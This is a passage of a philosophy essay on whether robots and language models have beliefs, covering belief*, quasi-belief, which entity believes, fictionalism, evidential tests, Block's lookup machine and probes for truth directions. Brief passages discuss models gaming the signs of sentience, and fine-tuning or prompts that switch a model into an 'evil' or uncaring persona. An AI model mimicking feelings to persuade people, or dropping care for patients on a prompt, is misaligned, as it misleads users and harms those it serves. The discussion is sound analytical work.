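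The natural explanation is that the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer. The pills are somewhere else, so their real location can't explain why it goes there. A single false belief* explains the route, the answer the robot gives on the way, and the question it asks when it arrives. Schwitzgebel adapts the case from a test in which a child sees one person put an object away and leave, sees another person move it, and has to say where the first person will look for it. The robot is in the position of the person who left, not the child, who has to predict what that person will do. The robot can therefore have the false belief* without understanding anything about what other people believe.

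Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk from "believes*". It is hard to pronounce, and plain "believes" will be more convenient even for those who are sure that robots feel nothing. After a while, this will stop seeming like a stretch, and anyone who asks whether the robot *really* believes anything will seem to be quibbling. He presents this as a change in what "belief" means, so people would need another word to talk about consciousness. In the current sense, a machine without experience would be at best an in-between believer, even if it were a perfect example of a believer*.

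### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system *quasi-believes* something if one can interpret its behaviour as believing it, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. He defines quasi-desire in the same way. He takes the definition from interpretivism, which holds that anything one can suitably interpret as having a belief has it. Chalmers notes that most philosophers reject interpretivism because they doubt that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief, so he uses the definition for quasi-belief instead.

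Chalmers's "quasi-belief" is a stipulated term, so it may be useless, but it can't be a mistaken theory of belief. If a robot's behaviour fits the belief that a patient is thirsty, an interpretivist will conclude that the robot believes the patient is thirsty. Chalmers concludes only that the robot quasi-believes this, and leaves open whether it also believes it. The claim that a machine has a particular quasi-belief is still factual, and the machine's behaviour can show it to be false.

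Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires together explain actions. In Chalmers's example, a language model quasi-believes that a certain solution to a problem would be most helpful, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can. Other things being equal, it will give that solution. A robot nurse that quasi-believes a patient is thirsty and quasi-desires his comfort will bring him water if nothing more urgent comes up. The explanation works whether or not these states are real beliefs and desires.

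"Belief*" and "quasi-belief" leave different things open. Schwitzgebel's asterisk removes only the part of his theory of belief that concerns experience, so a robot with a belief* would simply have a belief if it also had the right experiences. Chalmers leaves open whatever else belief might require, such as an internal representation with the right causal powers. Someone could therefore know everything about a robot's experiences and still not know whether its quasi-beliefs were beliefs.

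### Which entity has the belief

When the staff say that "it" thinks the pills are in the drawer, they seem to mean the machine on wheels. But the language model behind that machine might run in a distant data centre and guide a dozen other robots at the same time. Chalmers considers several candidates for what a person might be addressing when they talk to a language model, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews his reasons.

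One candidate for the believer is the model itself, meaning the mathematical function defined by its architecture and trained weights. Chalmers rejects it because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs would fit it. Another candidate is the hardware, which is concrete. But a company may process successive messages of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, on machines that may each be handling many other conversations at once. If the hardware were the believer, a patient who chatted with a robot for ten minutes might have spoken to several believers, each of which was also talking to other people.

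The two remaining candidates exist only in the running of the software. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in a particular conversation, on whatever hardware. If the company switches to a different model halfway through, one virtual instance ends and another begins. A *thread* is a series of instances, each of which takes over the record of the conversation from the one before, so the thread can continue through such a switch. Chalmers likens this handover to memory. In the version of his view reported in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the user is talking to a virtual instance if there is only one model, and to a thread if there are several.

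The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it runs through its layers again for each one. According to Birch, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run with the next, which is too little to make them one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also uses intermediate results from earlier tokens. When Llama 3 70B works on token 101, it uses 64,000 separate streams of such results (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. They think this also favours virtual instances over threads, even though a conversation that switches models would then involve more than one mind. But the same model could recompute all these results from the transcript, so Birch could say that they are not a further connection.

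In practice, a robot nurse's memory matters most. Suppose a patient tells it at midnight that his tablets make him sick, and at eight in the morning the doctor asks how he is. If the robot kept no record, whatever speaks to the doctor has no belief* about the nausea. If it kept a record and consults it, the morning instance takes over from the night instance much as one instance in a thread takes over from another, and the staff have good reason to speak of one nurse.

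### Make-believe and contact with the world

Others think that talk of a machine's beliefs is never literally true, or is apt only for certain machines. Mallory (2023) points out in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that, according to most theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is meaningless because it is produced without any intention to communicate. Yet people read it as meaningful and learn things from it. Mallory argues that they are playing a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop, like a doll that children imagine is a baby.

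Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR by repeating what users typed and asking stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but soon after she started talking to it, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play. If she had really believed somebody was in the computer, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

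Mallory is writing about what chatbots *say*, but the view extends easily to what they think. On a fictionalist view, "the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer" is literally false and true only in the game, but it can still convey a fact. Similarly, someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks the listener to imagine a boot in order to tell him where the town is. A fictionalist could therefore make all the predictions about the robot that Chalmers makes. They disagree about whether the sentence is literally false. The fictionalist says it is, while Chalmers leaves that open and uses a new word in place of "thinks" to say something literally true.

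Make-believe seems a better account of DOCTOR than of the pill robot. DOCTOR exists only if a user plays along, but the robot will go to the wrong drawer even when nobody is there to imagine anything. A fictionalist can reply that a prop has real properties too, including its movements, but then some real state of the robot explains why it went to that drawer, and the question is whether that state should be called a belief. Mallory limits the make-believe account to the chatbots of the time and allows that later systems might have intentions of their own.

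Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, advises caution with words such as "knows" and "believes" because they encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. People ordinarily ascribe beliefs to beings that act in the world and can test their beliefs against it. A language model by itself only predicts which words are likely to come next, so Shanahan doesn't think it truly has beliefs. He thinks the word fits better when the model is part of a larger system that uses tools, takes in images or controls a robot.

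Shanahan's point explains why talk of belief comes so naturally in the pill case. The robot looks in the drawer, finds nothing, and stops acting as though the pills were there. A chatbot with no access to the ward might keep saying they are in the drawer until somebody tells it otherwise. Schwitzgebel also expects talk of belief to be practically unavoidable for robots that share our spaces. But he allows that a system that produces only text can have beliefs*. This seems reasonable for a belief about the capital of France, which shows mostly in what one says. A belief that a patient needs help is different, because a nurse who has it will also act on it.

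### Are the new words too cheap, misleading or loaded?

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that it takes too little to have a quasi-belief. One could say that even ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model doesn't seem to be one of degree. Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap". His example is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which quasi-believes that the apartment occupies a certain space because it has a map.

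As with McCarthy's thermostat, saying that the Roomba has quasi-beliefs does little harm, because what matters is *which* quasi-beliefs a machine has. ELIZA has few if any. It asks questions, which might suggest a desire to know, but it draws no conclusions from the answers. It would also fail Schwitzgebel's conditions for believing almost any fact. So belief* is harder to have than quasi-belief, and someone who wants to exclude ELIZA can use the stricter word.

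Congdon's better objection is that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain will at once start talking like one, and Congdon doubts that something so easy to displace is a psychological state. Part of the answer is that playing a villain leaves most factual beliefs in place, since a villain who wants to poison somebody still needs to know which bottle contains the poison. The role mostly changes what the model appears to want and approve of. But a robot nurse's belief about its duty is closely tied to those apparent wants and approvals. If a visitor could type one sentence and the robot would stop acting as though it owed its patients care, it would hardly meet the condition of stability for a belief* that it did.

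Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence that these changes of character are more orderly than Congdon suggests. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to different characters it can adopt. A model trained further on the narrow task of writing insecure code can take on a broadly "evil" character in unrelated situations. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider two further views of which entity has the mind, both tying it to a persona. On either view, the villain might be a different believer from the nurse, rather than the same believer with new beliefs. No single believer would then hold both the nurse's beliefs and the villain's contradictory ones, but the robot could still harm a patient.

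Another worry is that words made from "belief" lead people to expect human patterns where there are none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew* the atomic numbers of manganese, iron and cobalt well enough to list them correctly, but in the same reply it gave iron's number as 27. A person who can recite the list seldom makes that mistake. A nurse who hears that the robot "knows" the medication schedule may assume that it also knows what to do when two entries conflict, as a colleague would. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that a model can lack quasi-beliefs in areas where it is erratic. This is a good reason to keep the word, but the word doesn't show where the core ends. Schwitzgebel says that finding this boundary is the practical problem. The staff would have to test the robot on conflicting entries to find it, and until then they should say only that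 the robot knows* the schedule in ordinary cases.

The prefix "quasi" has its own drawback, because it usually suggests something second-rate or fake. A speaker may begin by leaving open whether the robot really believes something and end up assuming, without any argument, that it doesn't. The definition doesn't support that assumption. People have quasi-beliefs too, since one can interpret their behaviour in the same way, and theirs are also beliefs. In the abstract of a May 2026 lecture, Chalmers calls language models "at least" quasi-agents, which allows that they may be more. The asterisk carries the opposite risk, because if people drop it, as Schwitzgebel expects, they may come to assume that robots have everything that human believers have.

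### From prediction to blame

Suppose the patient misses a dose because the robot went to the wrong drawer. If a human nurse had done this, "she thought the pills were in there" would explain what happened, and it might also excuse her, depending on whether she ought to have checked. Saying that the robot thought the pills were in there explains the missed dose equally well, and a technician who hears it knows to find out why nobody updated the robot's record. But only someone who could have been to blame needs an excuse, and we can't tell from the explanation whether the robot could have been to blame.

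Chalmers designed the term "quasi-belief" to be neutral about whether a machine really believes anything, so it can't settle whether a robot can be blamed if blame requires real beliefs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that behaviour alone can't settle whether quasi-beliefs are real either. Language models are harder still to judge, because developers train them to reproduce human conversation, and they may show the outward signs of a belief just because people do. Fictionalism is even less help to someone who wants to blame the robot, because it makes the blame part of the fiction, like a theatregoer's blame of Iago.

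Predicting what a robot will do also doesn't require settling which entity has the belief. A technician can treat the robot, the model or the conversation as the believer, whichever gives the best forecast. Blame, however, has to fall on whoever acted, and Beckmann and Butlin note that people hold individuals responsible for their own actions, not for those of others. If the believer was a conversation thread that ended at midnight, it no longer exists when the day shift discovers the missed dose. Retraining the model would change robots in other hospitals that had nothing to do with the missed dose. A robot that keeps its memories from shift to shift is a better candidate for blame, because in the morning it at least remembers going to the drawer.

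Sullins could build his argument on belief* alone. Its first premise would then be easy to accept, even for Schwitzgebel, who can say that a robot believes* it has a duty while leaving its consciousness open. But the third premise would also have to use belief*, so it would become the claim that a machine can be a moral agent because it has a belief* about duty. This is a stronger claim than the same premise about belief, since it covers machines that lack whatever experience adds to believing. Anyone who drops the asterisk between the two premises will not notice that the third has become harder to defend.

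## When behaviour is best explained by a belief

The second premise of Sullins's argument is that a belief about duty is the best explanation of some machine behaviour. Before asking what would make a belief one about *duty*, we need to know when behaviour supports ascribing any belief to a machine, even a humble one. Suppose a robot nurse brings a patient her evening tablet at eight and finds the bed empty, because a porter has taken her for an X-ray. At nine it comes back with the tablet, and the ward sister remarks that it knows the patient missed her dose. (Anyone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can read "belief" as Schwitzgebel's "belief*" here, since the question is what the behaviour shows about the robot's states, felt or unfelt.)

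### Useful, best or only

The sister may mean only that thinking of the robot this way helps her predict what it will do. That could be true even if the robot had no beliefs. Similarly, navigators find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although there is no such sphere. She makes a stronger claim if she means that the belief explains the robot's return better than anything else does. The strongest claim is that nothing else explains it, which is how Sullins words his condition.

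That claim is hardly ever true of a machine whose code is available, since an engineer could in principle trace the robot's return through its software. If the robot runs on a language model, the trace will contain an enormous number of multiplications and won't help the sister, but it will still explain the return. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, presume that the laws of physics could explain and predict human behaviour too. If an explanation at that level ruled out beliefs, human nurses would have no beliefs either.

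One could read "only" more leniently, to mean the only explanation anyone could use in practice. List (2025) comes close to this in *Can AI systems have free will?*, where he says that ascribing agency to an AI system is warranted if the system is too complex for other explanations to be feasible. But which explanations are feasible depends on the observer's tools. If agency required that no other explanation be feasible, a robot nurse could stop being an agent because its manufacturer bought faster computers, even though the robot had not changed.

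It is safer to require that the belief be the *best* explanation, because even a complete trace that is easy to obtain might explain the behaviour less well. Roughly, Lederman and Mahowald hold that ascribing beliefs and desires explains a thing's behaviour well if the explanation is sufficiently simple compared with its rivals and sufficiently accurate in its predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining the fall by gravity, but it predicts less accurately what the apple would do in other circumstances. Using the biology of somebody's cells to explain why she bought a coffee is far more complicated than saying that she wanted one, and the gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the added complexity.

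A chess computer is a less clear case. One can say that it considers the possible moves and chooses the one it rates highest. List points out that one can also describe it as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. This description mentions no choices and seems to explain the play just as well, so List would not ascribe choice to the computer, since he does so only where it is "explanatorily clearly superior". But a full table of positions and replies would be unmanageably long, and the short way to state the rule is that the program picks the move with the highest score. List concedes in a footnote that stating the rule this way may not eliminate choice at all. It seems fairer to say that a chess computer has something like beliefs, but only about the board.

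### The charge of seeing beliefs everywhere

DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that people who ascribe beliefs wherever this makes sense of behaviour will ascribe far too many. They will say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to get rid of the dust. Such an explanation may account for the behaviour and still be wrong about the machine. DeVita also thinks that people evolved to read the minds of creatures with nervous systems like their own, so when a chatbot triggers the same habit, this is not evidence that it has a mind.

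He is right about the habit, but the second premise doesn't rely on it. The premise requires comparing explanations, and for many machines an explanation based on beliefs or desires won't be the best one. If a vacuum cleaner just turns whenever it bumps into something, we can predict its path better from that routine than from a desire for clean floors.

DeVita also objects that words like "believes" refer to states of living brains and cause confusion when people apply them to machines. If being a state of a living brain were part of the meaning of "belief", no behaviour could show that a robot had one. Functionalists and interpretivists deny that this is part of the meaning, so DeVita needs an argument against them as well as a warning about confusion. He offers an alternative vocabulary of "cognitive graphs", which are diagrams of how a system gets from a query, through its stored information,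 to an output. In a "K-state", the counterpart of knowledge, a system asked about the colour of the sky settles on one answer. In a "B-state", the counterpart of belief, it also attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. In a "D-state", the counterpart of desire, it ranks the possible answers relative to a goal and gives the top one.

These graphs usefully make degrees of certainty explicit. But DeVita says that a system has such a state only if it is *interpretable* as handling queries in roughly this way, which brings back the interpretation he wanted to avoid. The graphs also don't obviously account for the robot's return at nine o'clock, because nobody had asked the robot anything.

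### Explanation as evidence

DeVita's worry that a successful explanation may be inaccurate does count against interpretivism, the view that being a believer is nothing more than being well explained as one. List takes much from Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, but he treats explanatory success as an *indicator* of agency, not as what agency consists in. His driving licence, for example, indicates that he can drive, but having the licence isn't what makes him able to. Similarly, the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

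On this view, a belief can be the best available explanation of what a robot does even though the robot has no such belief, just as someone can have a licence and be unable to drive. The view suits Sullins's purpose better than interpretivism does, because he wants real moral agents, and it would be odd if being one were a matter of how well somebody could explain the robot. The drawback is that the inference from behaviour to belief becomes fallible, and one has to say what the behaviour is evidence of. List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states.

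List argues that people can describe the same system at several levels, and that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another incorrect. This is his reply to a critic who might accept talk of beliefs as a useful heuristic but insist that the robot is really just a mechanism carrying out an algorithm. A neuroscientist can describe a voter as a network of cells, and a political scientist can describe her as preferring one party's policies. Software engineers also need to talk about what an application does, although the computer runs it by passing electricity through chips.

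Grzankowski and colleagues pose a similar challenge to anyone who says that a language model is "just doing matrix multiplication". That description debunks the model's beliefs only if we cannot accept it and still say that the model has beliefs. Critics must therefore either accept that neurophysiology also debunks human beliefs or explain why the two cases differ. Some philosophers think that neural causes leave nothing for beliefs to cause. Most people would find that hard to accept, since it implies that nobody has ever reached for a glass because they wanted a drink.

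### What makes the difference

List also has a test for whether a high-level state really controls what a system does. He uses it in an account of free will, which on his view requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Suppose he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. The intention is what he calls a difference-making cause of the movement if two counterfactual claims are true:

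- If he did not have the intention, he would not raise his arm.
- If he had the intention in other, similar circumstances, he would also raise his arm.

For the robot nurse, this means that it would not have returned with the tablet if it had not believed the patient had missed her dose. It also means that, with this belief, it would have returned in similar circumstances, for instance if the lift had been slow or the patient had been back in bed for ten minutes longer.

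The exact state of the robot's circuits at nine o'clock usually fails this test. If one irrelevant bit in its memory had been different, perhaps because the corridor was slightly warmer, the robot would not have been in exactly that state, but it would still have gone back to the patient. So its return did not depend on that exact state. The belief does better because many different circuit states can realise it, and the return depends on what those states have in common. List takes the term "control variable" from other philosophers for something that systematically changes an outcome when it is changed. He argues that exact brain states are too fine-grained to be control variables for human actions, which is why giving people information usually influences them more effectively than intervening in their brains.

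Even a complete trace of the robot's code can be a poor explanation of why it came back. The trace gives a state that was sufficient for the return, but it includes thousands of details that made no difference. A sister who wants to stop unnecessary trips needs to know that she can do so by telling the robot that the patient has had her tablet.

Passing the test doesn't show that the controlling state is a *belief*. A simple delivery program might set a marker to 1 if nobody has taken a tablet from the tray, and send the robot back an hour later whenever the marker is 1. With the marker at 0, the robot would not have returned, and with the marker at 1, it would have returned whether or not the lift was slow. The marker is a difference-making cause, but it is hardly more of a belief than the reading on a thermostat. A nurse's belief that a patient has missed a dose would affect much else that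 she does. She would look for the patient if he had been moved to another ward, mention the missed dose to the doctor, and check how soon the next one was due. We can find out whether the robot has anything similar only by changing the situation in ways that the simple program doesn't allow for.

### Ten altered situations

Suppose an observer invents ten situations in which the patient has missed her tablet but going back to her bed an hour later may not be the right thing to do. In one, she is now on another ward. In another, she is asleep, and her notes say not to wake her. In a third, somebody else is in her bed. Before each trial, the observer writes down what a nurse would do if they wanted the patient to have her tablet and believed she had missed it. The hypothesis has to include the aim as well as the belief, because somebody who didn't care about the patient could have the same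 belief and do nothing.

The observer compares two hypotheses. If the robot follows a fixed script, it will do the right thing with probability 0.3 in each situation, since returning to the bed will sometimes happen to be right. If it acts on a belief that the patient has missed a dose, the probability is 0.9. It does the right thing eight times and the wrong thing twice. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly this result favours the belief, is

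(0.9 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.1 / 0.7)² = 6561 / 49 ≈ 134.

The result is about 134 times as probable if the robot has the belief as it is if the robot follows the script. The odds that it has the belief also depend on how plausible the two hypotheses were beforehand, so they are not necessarily 134 to 1. An engineer who had thought the script a hundred times more likely should now consider the belief slightly more likely, at about 57 per cent. The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the result. With seven right acts, it would have been only about 6 to 1, and six would have favoured the script by about 3 to 1.

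The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the ten situations had differed only in which bed the patient was in, a robot that could cope with one would probably cope with all of them, and ten successes would be little more evidence than one. The ten situations also don't cover all of List's test, because the patient has missed her dose in every one. The observer should add some in which she has had it, perhaps from another nurse, to check that the robot then stays away.

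The two wrong acts don't prove that the robot lacked the belief. Grzankowski and colleagues recall Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, by which someone can have an ability and still fail to show it on a particular occasion. Language models, for example, have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks of text and not letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The robot may likewise have misread a wristband. But an observer who excuses every failure this way can no longer discover that the robot lacks the belief. It is better to allow for some failures in advance, as the figure of 0.9 does.

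### Imitation as a third hypothesis

Perhaps the robot learned from the records of thousands of nurses and does whatever they usually did in similar situations. Nurses usually do the right thing, so the imitation hypothesis could also give each right act a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio between belief and imitation would then be 1. If all three hypotheses were equally plausible at the start, the script would now have a probability of less than half a per cent, while belief and imitation would each have nearly 50 per cent. More trials of the same kind would not help decide between them.

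Saying that a robot imitates people may only describe how it acquired its abilities, which doesn't rule out explaining its behaviour by a belief. Nursing students also learn by watching nurses, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about their patients. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about language models. Predicting the next word of a text is a very general task, and parts of it consist of arithmetic or logic problems. Training a model to predict text may therefore have taught it to reason, or only to match superficial patterns. The description of the training fits both possibilities, so it can't count against either. If imitation is instead offered as an explanation that would fit any output at all, it is uninformative. It may be simpler than an explanation that mentions beliefs, but simplicity decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good.

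Imitation is a real alternative to belief as an explanation if it means that the robot matches the surface of each situation to its records and doesn't keep track of the dose internally. The two explanations predict different behaviour whenever the usual response would be wrong. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon then refuses to operate on the son because "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models kept giving this answer to altered versions in which the mother had died, which looks like matching. Yet people make a similar mistake when they say how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah. Such a mistake shows that a system matched patterns on that occasion, but not that it can do nothing else.

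The observer on the ward could use the same idea. Suppose the sister announces that, for the rest of the week, patients who have taken their evening tablet will turn their cup upside down. If the records contain no such custom, a robot that only matches surface patterns will probably ignore the cups or tidy them away, while one that keeps track of doses can use them to tell who has taken a tablet. If the chance of acting correctly on the new signal is 0.3 for the first robot and 0.9 for the second, four successes in four trials would favour belief over matching by 81 to 1.

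### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald look for a similar case in language. They challenge the view, associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions. They call this view bibliotechnism. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did, and bibliotechnists must say that a language model's words get their meaning from human writing in a similar way.

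Models' ability to write new sentences doesn't refute this. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the name in a human sentence with another name and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it has meaning because its name and structure come from human writing. They think most of what language models write can have meaning in the same way, since the models assemble human words in ways that depend on human writing being intelligible.

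Invented names are harder to account for. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person and state true facts about that person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre. Probably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have got this reference from earlier texts. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a stronger test, in which the things named are new as well as the names. The model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts, and describes the picture using those names.

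A bibliotechnist could look for human intentions elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places. The name might get its reference from the people who rated the model's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could do the task nearly as well. The reference might instead depend on the intentions of the model's creators, much as a thermometer can indicate a temperature that nobody has thought about. But then the same model would produce meaningful text if its creators had built it as a chatbot and not if they had built it only to measure how probable sentences are, which seems odd. The person who wrote the prompt might have intended the name to refer to somebody, but the model would give the same answer if a random process had generated the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader's intentions are the most promising candidate,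 but a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has formed in sand even though it means nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how it will answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, if interpretivism is true, such cases are direct evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, so anyone who thinks interpretivism might be true should become more confident that they do. They add that having beliefs wouldn't make the models especially intelligent, since rabbits and spiders have beliefs too.

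Lederman and Mahowald's argument is good evidence against the idea that a model can only copy particular facts and names, but weaker evidence against the idea that it copies *kinds* of performance. Human texts contain many riddles that describe a famous person without naming them, and GPT-4 may have learned the general form of such riddles. To fill in the form, however, it had to keep "Marion Starlight" connected with facts about one man through several sentences, so something in the model must have maintained that connection. Lederman and Mahowald allow that this might be a more general kind of representation than a belief.

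If a patient calls her tablets "the chalky ones", and the robot asks the next day whether the chalky ones still make her feel sick, it must have kept a similar connection between the name and the tablets. The sister has more reason to call this a belief, because the robot can also act on it. If the pharmacy switches the patient to smooth, coated tablets, a robot that understood the name should stop using it, or ask the patient what she calls the new ones.

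### The machine that looks everything up

A machine could in principle pass every test, however inventive, without having any beliefs. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes one such machine. A very large and clever team writes down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would reply to each remark. The machine stores all these conversations. When somebody types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and repeats the process.

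This machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply it gives. He accepts that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own. He compares his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block extends the case to robots by arguing that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. Programmers could then, in principle, list every possible sequence of inputs and write a response to each. They could use the list to make a robot nurse that did everything a good nurse would do, in any situation, by looking up the response.

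If Block is right, behaviour doesn't settle whether a machine has beliefs, because two machines could behave alike in all possible circumstances even if one worked out its responses and the other looked them up. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its *linguistic behaviour*, rather than its inner processes, shows this. He likens the machine to a suitor who recites lines of poetry that somebody else whispers to him. This reply seems to stretch the word "behaviour", because the suitor's audience hears exactly what it would hear from a poet and can discover the difference only by finding out where the lines come from.

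Block's machine is a serious problem for anyone who *defines* belief by what a machine is disposed to do. It is less of a problem for List, who treats behaviour as evidence, which can mislead. It also gives us little reason to doubt any real robot. Block's crude estimate is that an hour-long test allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't weaken his argument, because a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute a definition. But someone who wants the best explanation of what a hospital robot did can take into account the limits of its memory. If it copes with far more new situations than it could have stored responses for, it must be working some of them out.

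Smaller versions of Block's machine could exist. Block suggests combining a limited stock of stored conversations with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's ELIZA, and thinks the result might do as well as most people in a test of conversation. A robot nurse could have stored responses for the hundred most common situations and vague remarks for all the others. It would impress visitors, and an observer would have to see it in unusual situations to discover that it worked this way.

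List's difference-making test alone doesn't exclude the full-sized machine. We could group all the points in its stored sequences at which a real nurse would believe that the patient had missed a dose. Being at one of those points would then make a difference to whether the machine went back to the patient. But the points would have nothing in common inside the machine. Only the programmers, who had a missed dose in mind when they wrote those responses, would connect them. So it is reasonable to require, in addition to List's two counterfactuals, that a single kind of internal state or process produce the various responses. We then have to look inside the robot as well as watch it, and the second premise becomes a claim about what best explains all the evidence.

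### The gaming problem

Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews, a philosopher who works on animal minds, describe a difficulty with real machines that they call the gaming problem (YFile, 2023). A system with no feelings games the signs of sentience if it uses human-made training data to mimic behaviour that would persuade people that it feels. It doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* discusses Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who made headlines by saying that a language model might have feelings. Even if such a system shows all the signs of sentience, it may show them because it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us.

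A language model could have learned to complain of pain by reading about how people in pain behave, whereas a dog that guards an injured paw can't have learned to do so that way. The complaint is about as probable from a trained model that feels nothing as from one that feels pain, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the complaint is almost no evidence either way. Babic and Wilson argue that we can't now establish whether statistical learning models, including today's language models, are conscious, and that we are unlikely to be able to in the foreseeable future.

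The problem is less severe for beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly fully explains why a model produces such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the claim that it has experiences. But they don't think the same holds for many other mental capacities, because a model might have acquired those through its training. List quotes Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that beliefs might help a language model predict text, just as an accurate map of the world helps people act. Similarly, a robot will have trouble finding a patient who has moved to another ward unless something in it registers where she is, whereas it can talk convincingly about pain without feeling any. Laboratory evidence is needed to establish whether training has in fact produced beliefs in language models.

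Some signs of belief are easy to fake. Human writing contains many statements by nurses that they care about their patients and would never neglect them, and a language model can produce more of these whatever its other states are. The robot's telling the patient that it owes her its care is therefore very weak evidence that it believes so. Its search for her after the X-ray is better evidence that it believes she has missed a dose, but a robot that only wanted complete medication records would have looked for her too.

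## What tests show about beliefs in present AI systems

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest looking for beliefs inside a language model, partly because the bets economists use to find out what people believe work badly on it. A person who would rather have a dollar if it rains tomorrow than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely, but a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. Researchers can also read every number inside a model, change some of them, and restart it with no memory of the previous conversation, which they can't do with a person.

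Researchers are looking for a way that a model marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses these marks to generate text. They can do this without settling whether the model is conscious. The early study *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changed the beliefs that followed from it and left unrelated ones alone.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

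Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model's training should have given it true beliefs, the state mostly marks true sentences as true. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model does so well.
- Coherence: the marks are roughly consistent. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference. It also covers compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
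- Uniformity: researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject, whether the sentence is about cities or about numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief, so changing the state changes what the model writes.

Suppose a number in a robot nurse's software is always high when a patient has had her tablet and low when she hasn't, but no other part of the software reads it. If an engineer sets the number to the wrong value, the robot behaves exactly as before. The number is an accurate internal state, but it fails the standard of use. A state could also be coherent without being accurate. If it marked sentences by whether they are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, its marks would be about as consistent as the stories, but they would be unreliable about the real London.

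Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, that a model represent truth in the same way across subjects, is partly practical. They accept that a model might keep track of truth in one way for cities and another for numbers. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have trouble finding them.

### What a probe finds

The usual tool for finding such a state is a probe, a simple program separate from the model. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for many sentences that they know to be true or false, and train the probe to tell from the activations alone which sentences were true. A common kind of probe calculates

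probability of "true" = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b),

where the h's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers that the training adjusts, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The w's pick out a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe also works on new sentences, researchers may call this a truth direction.

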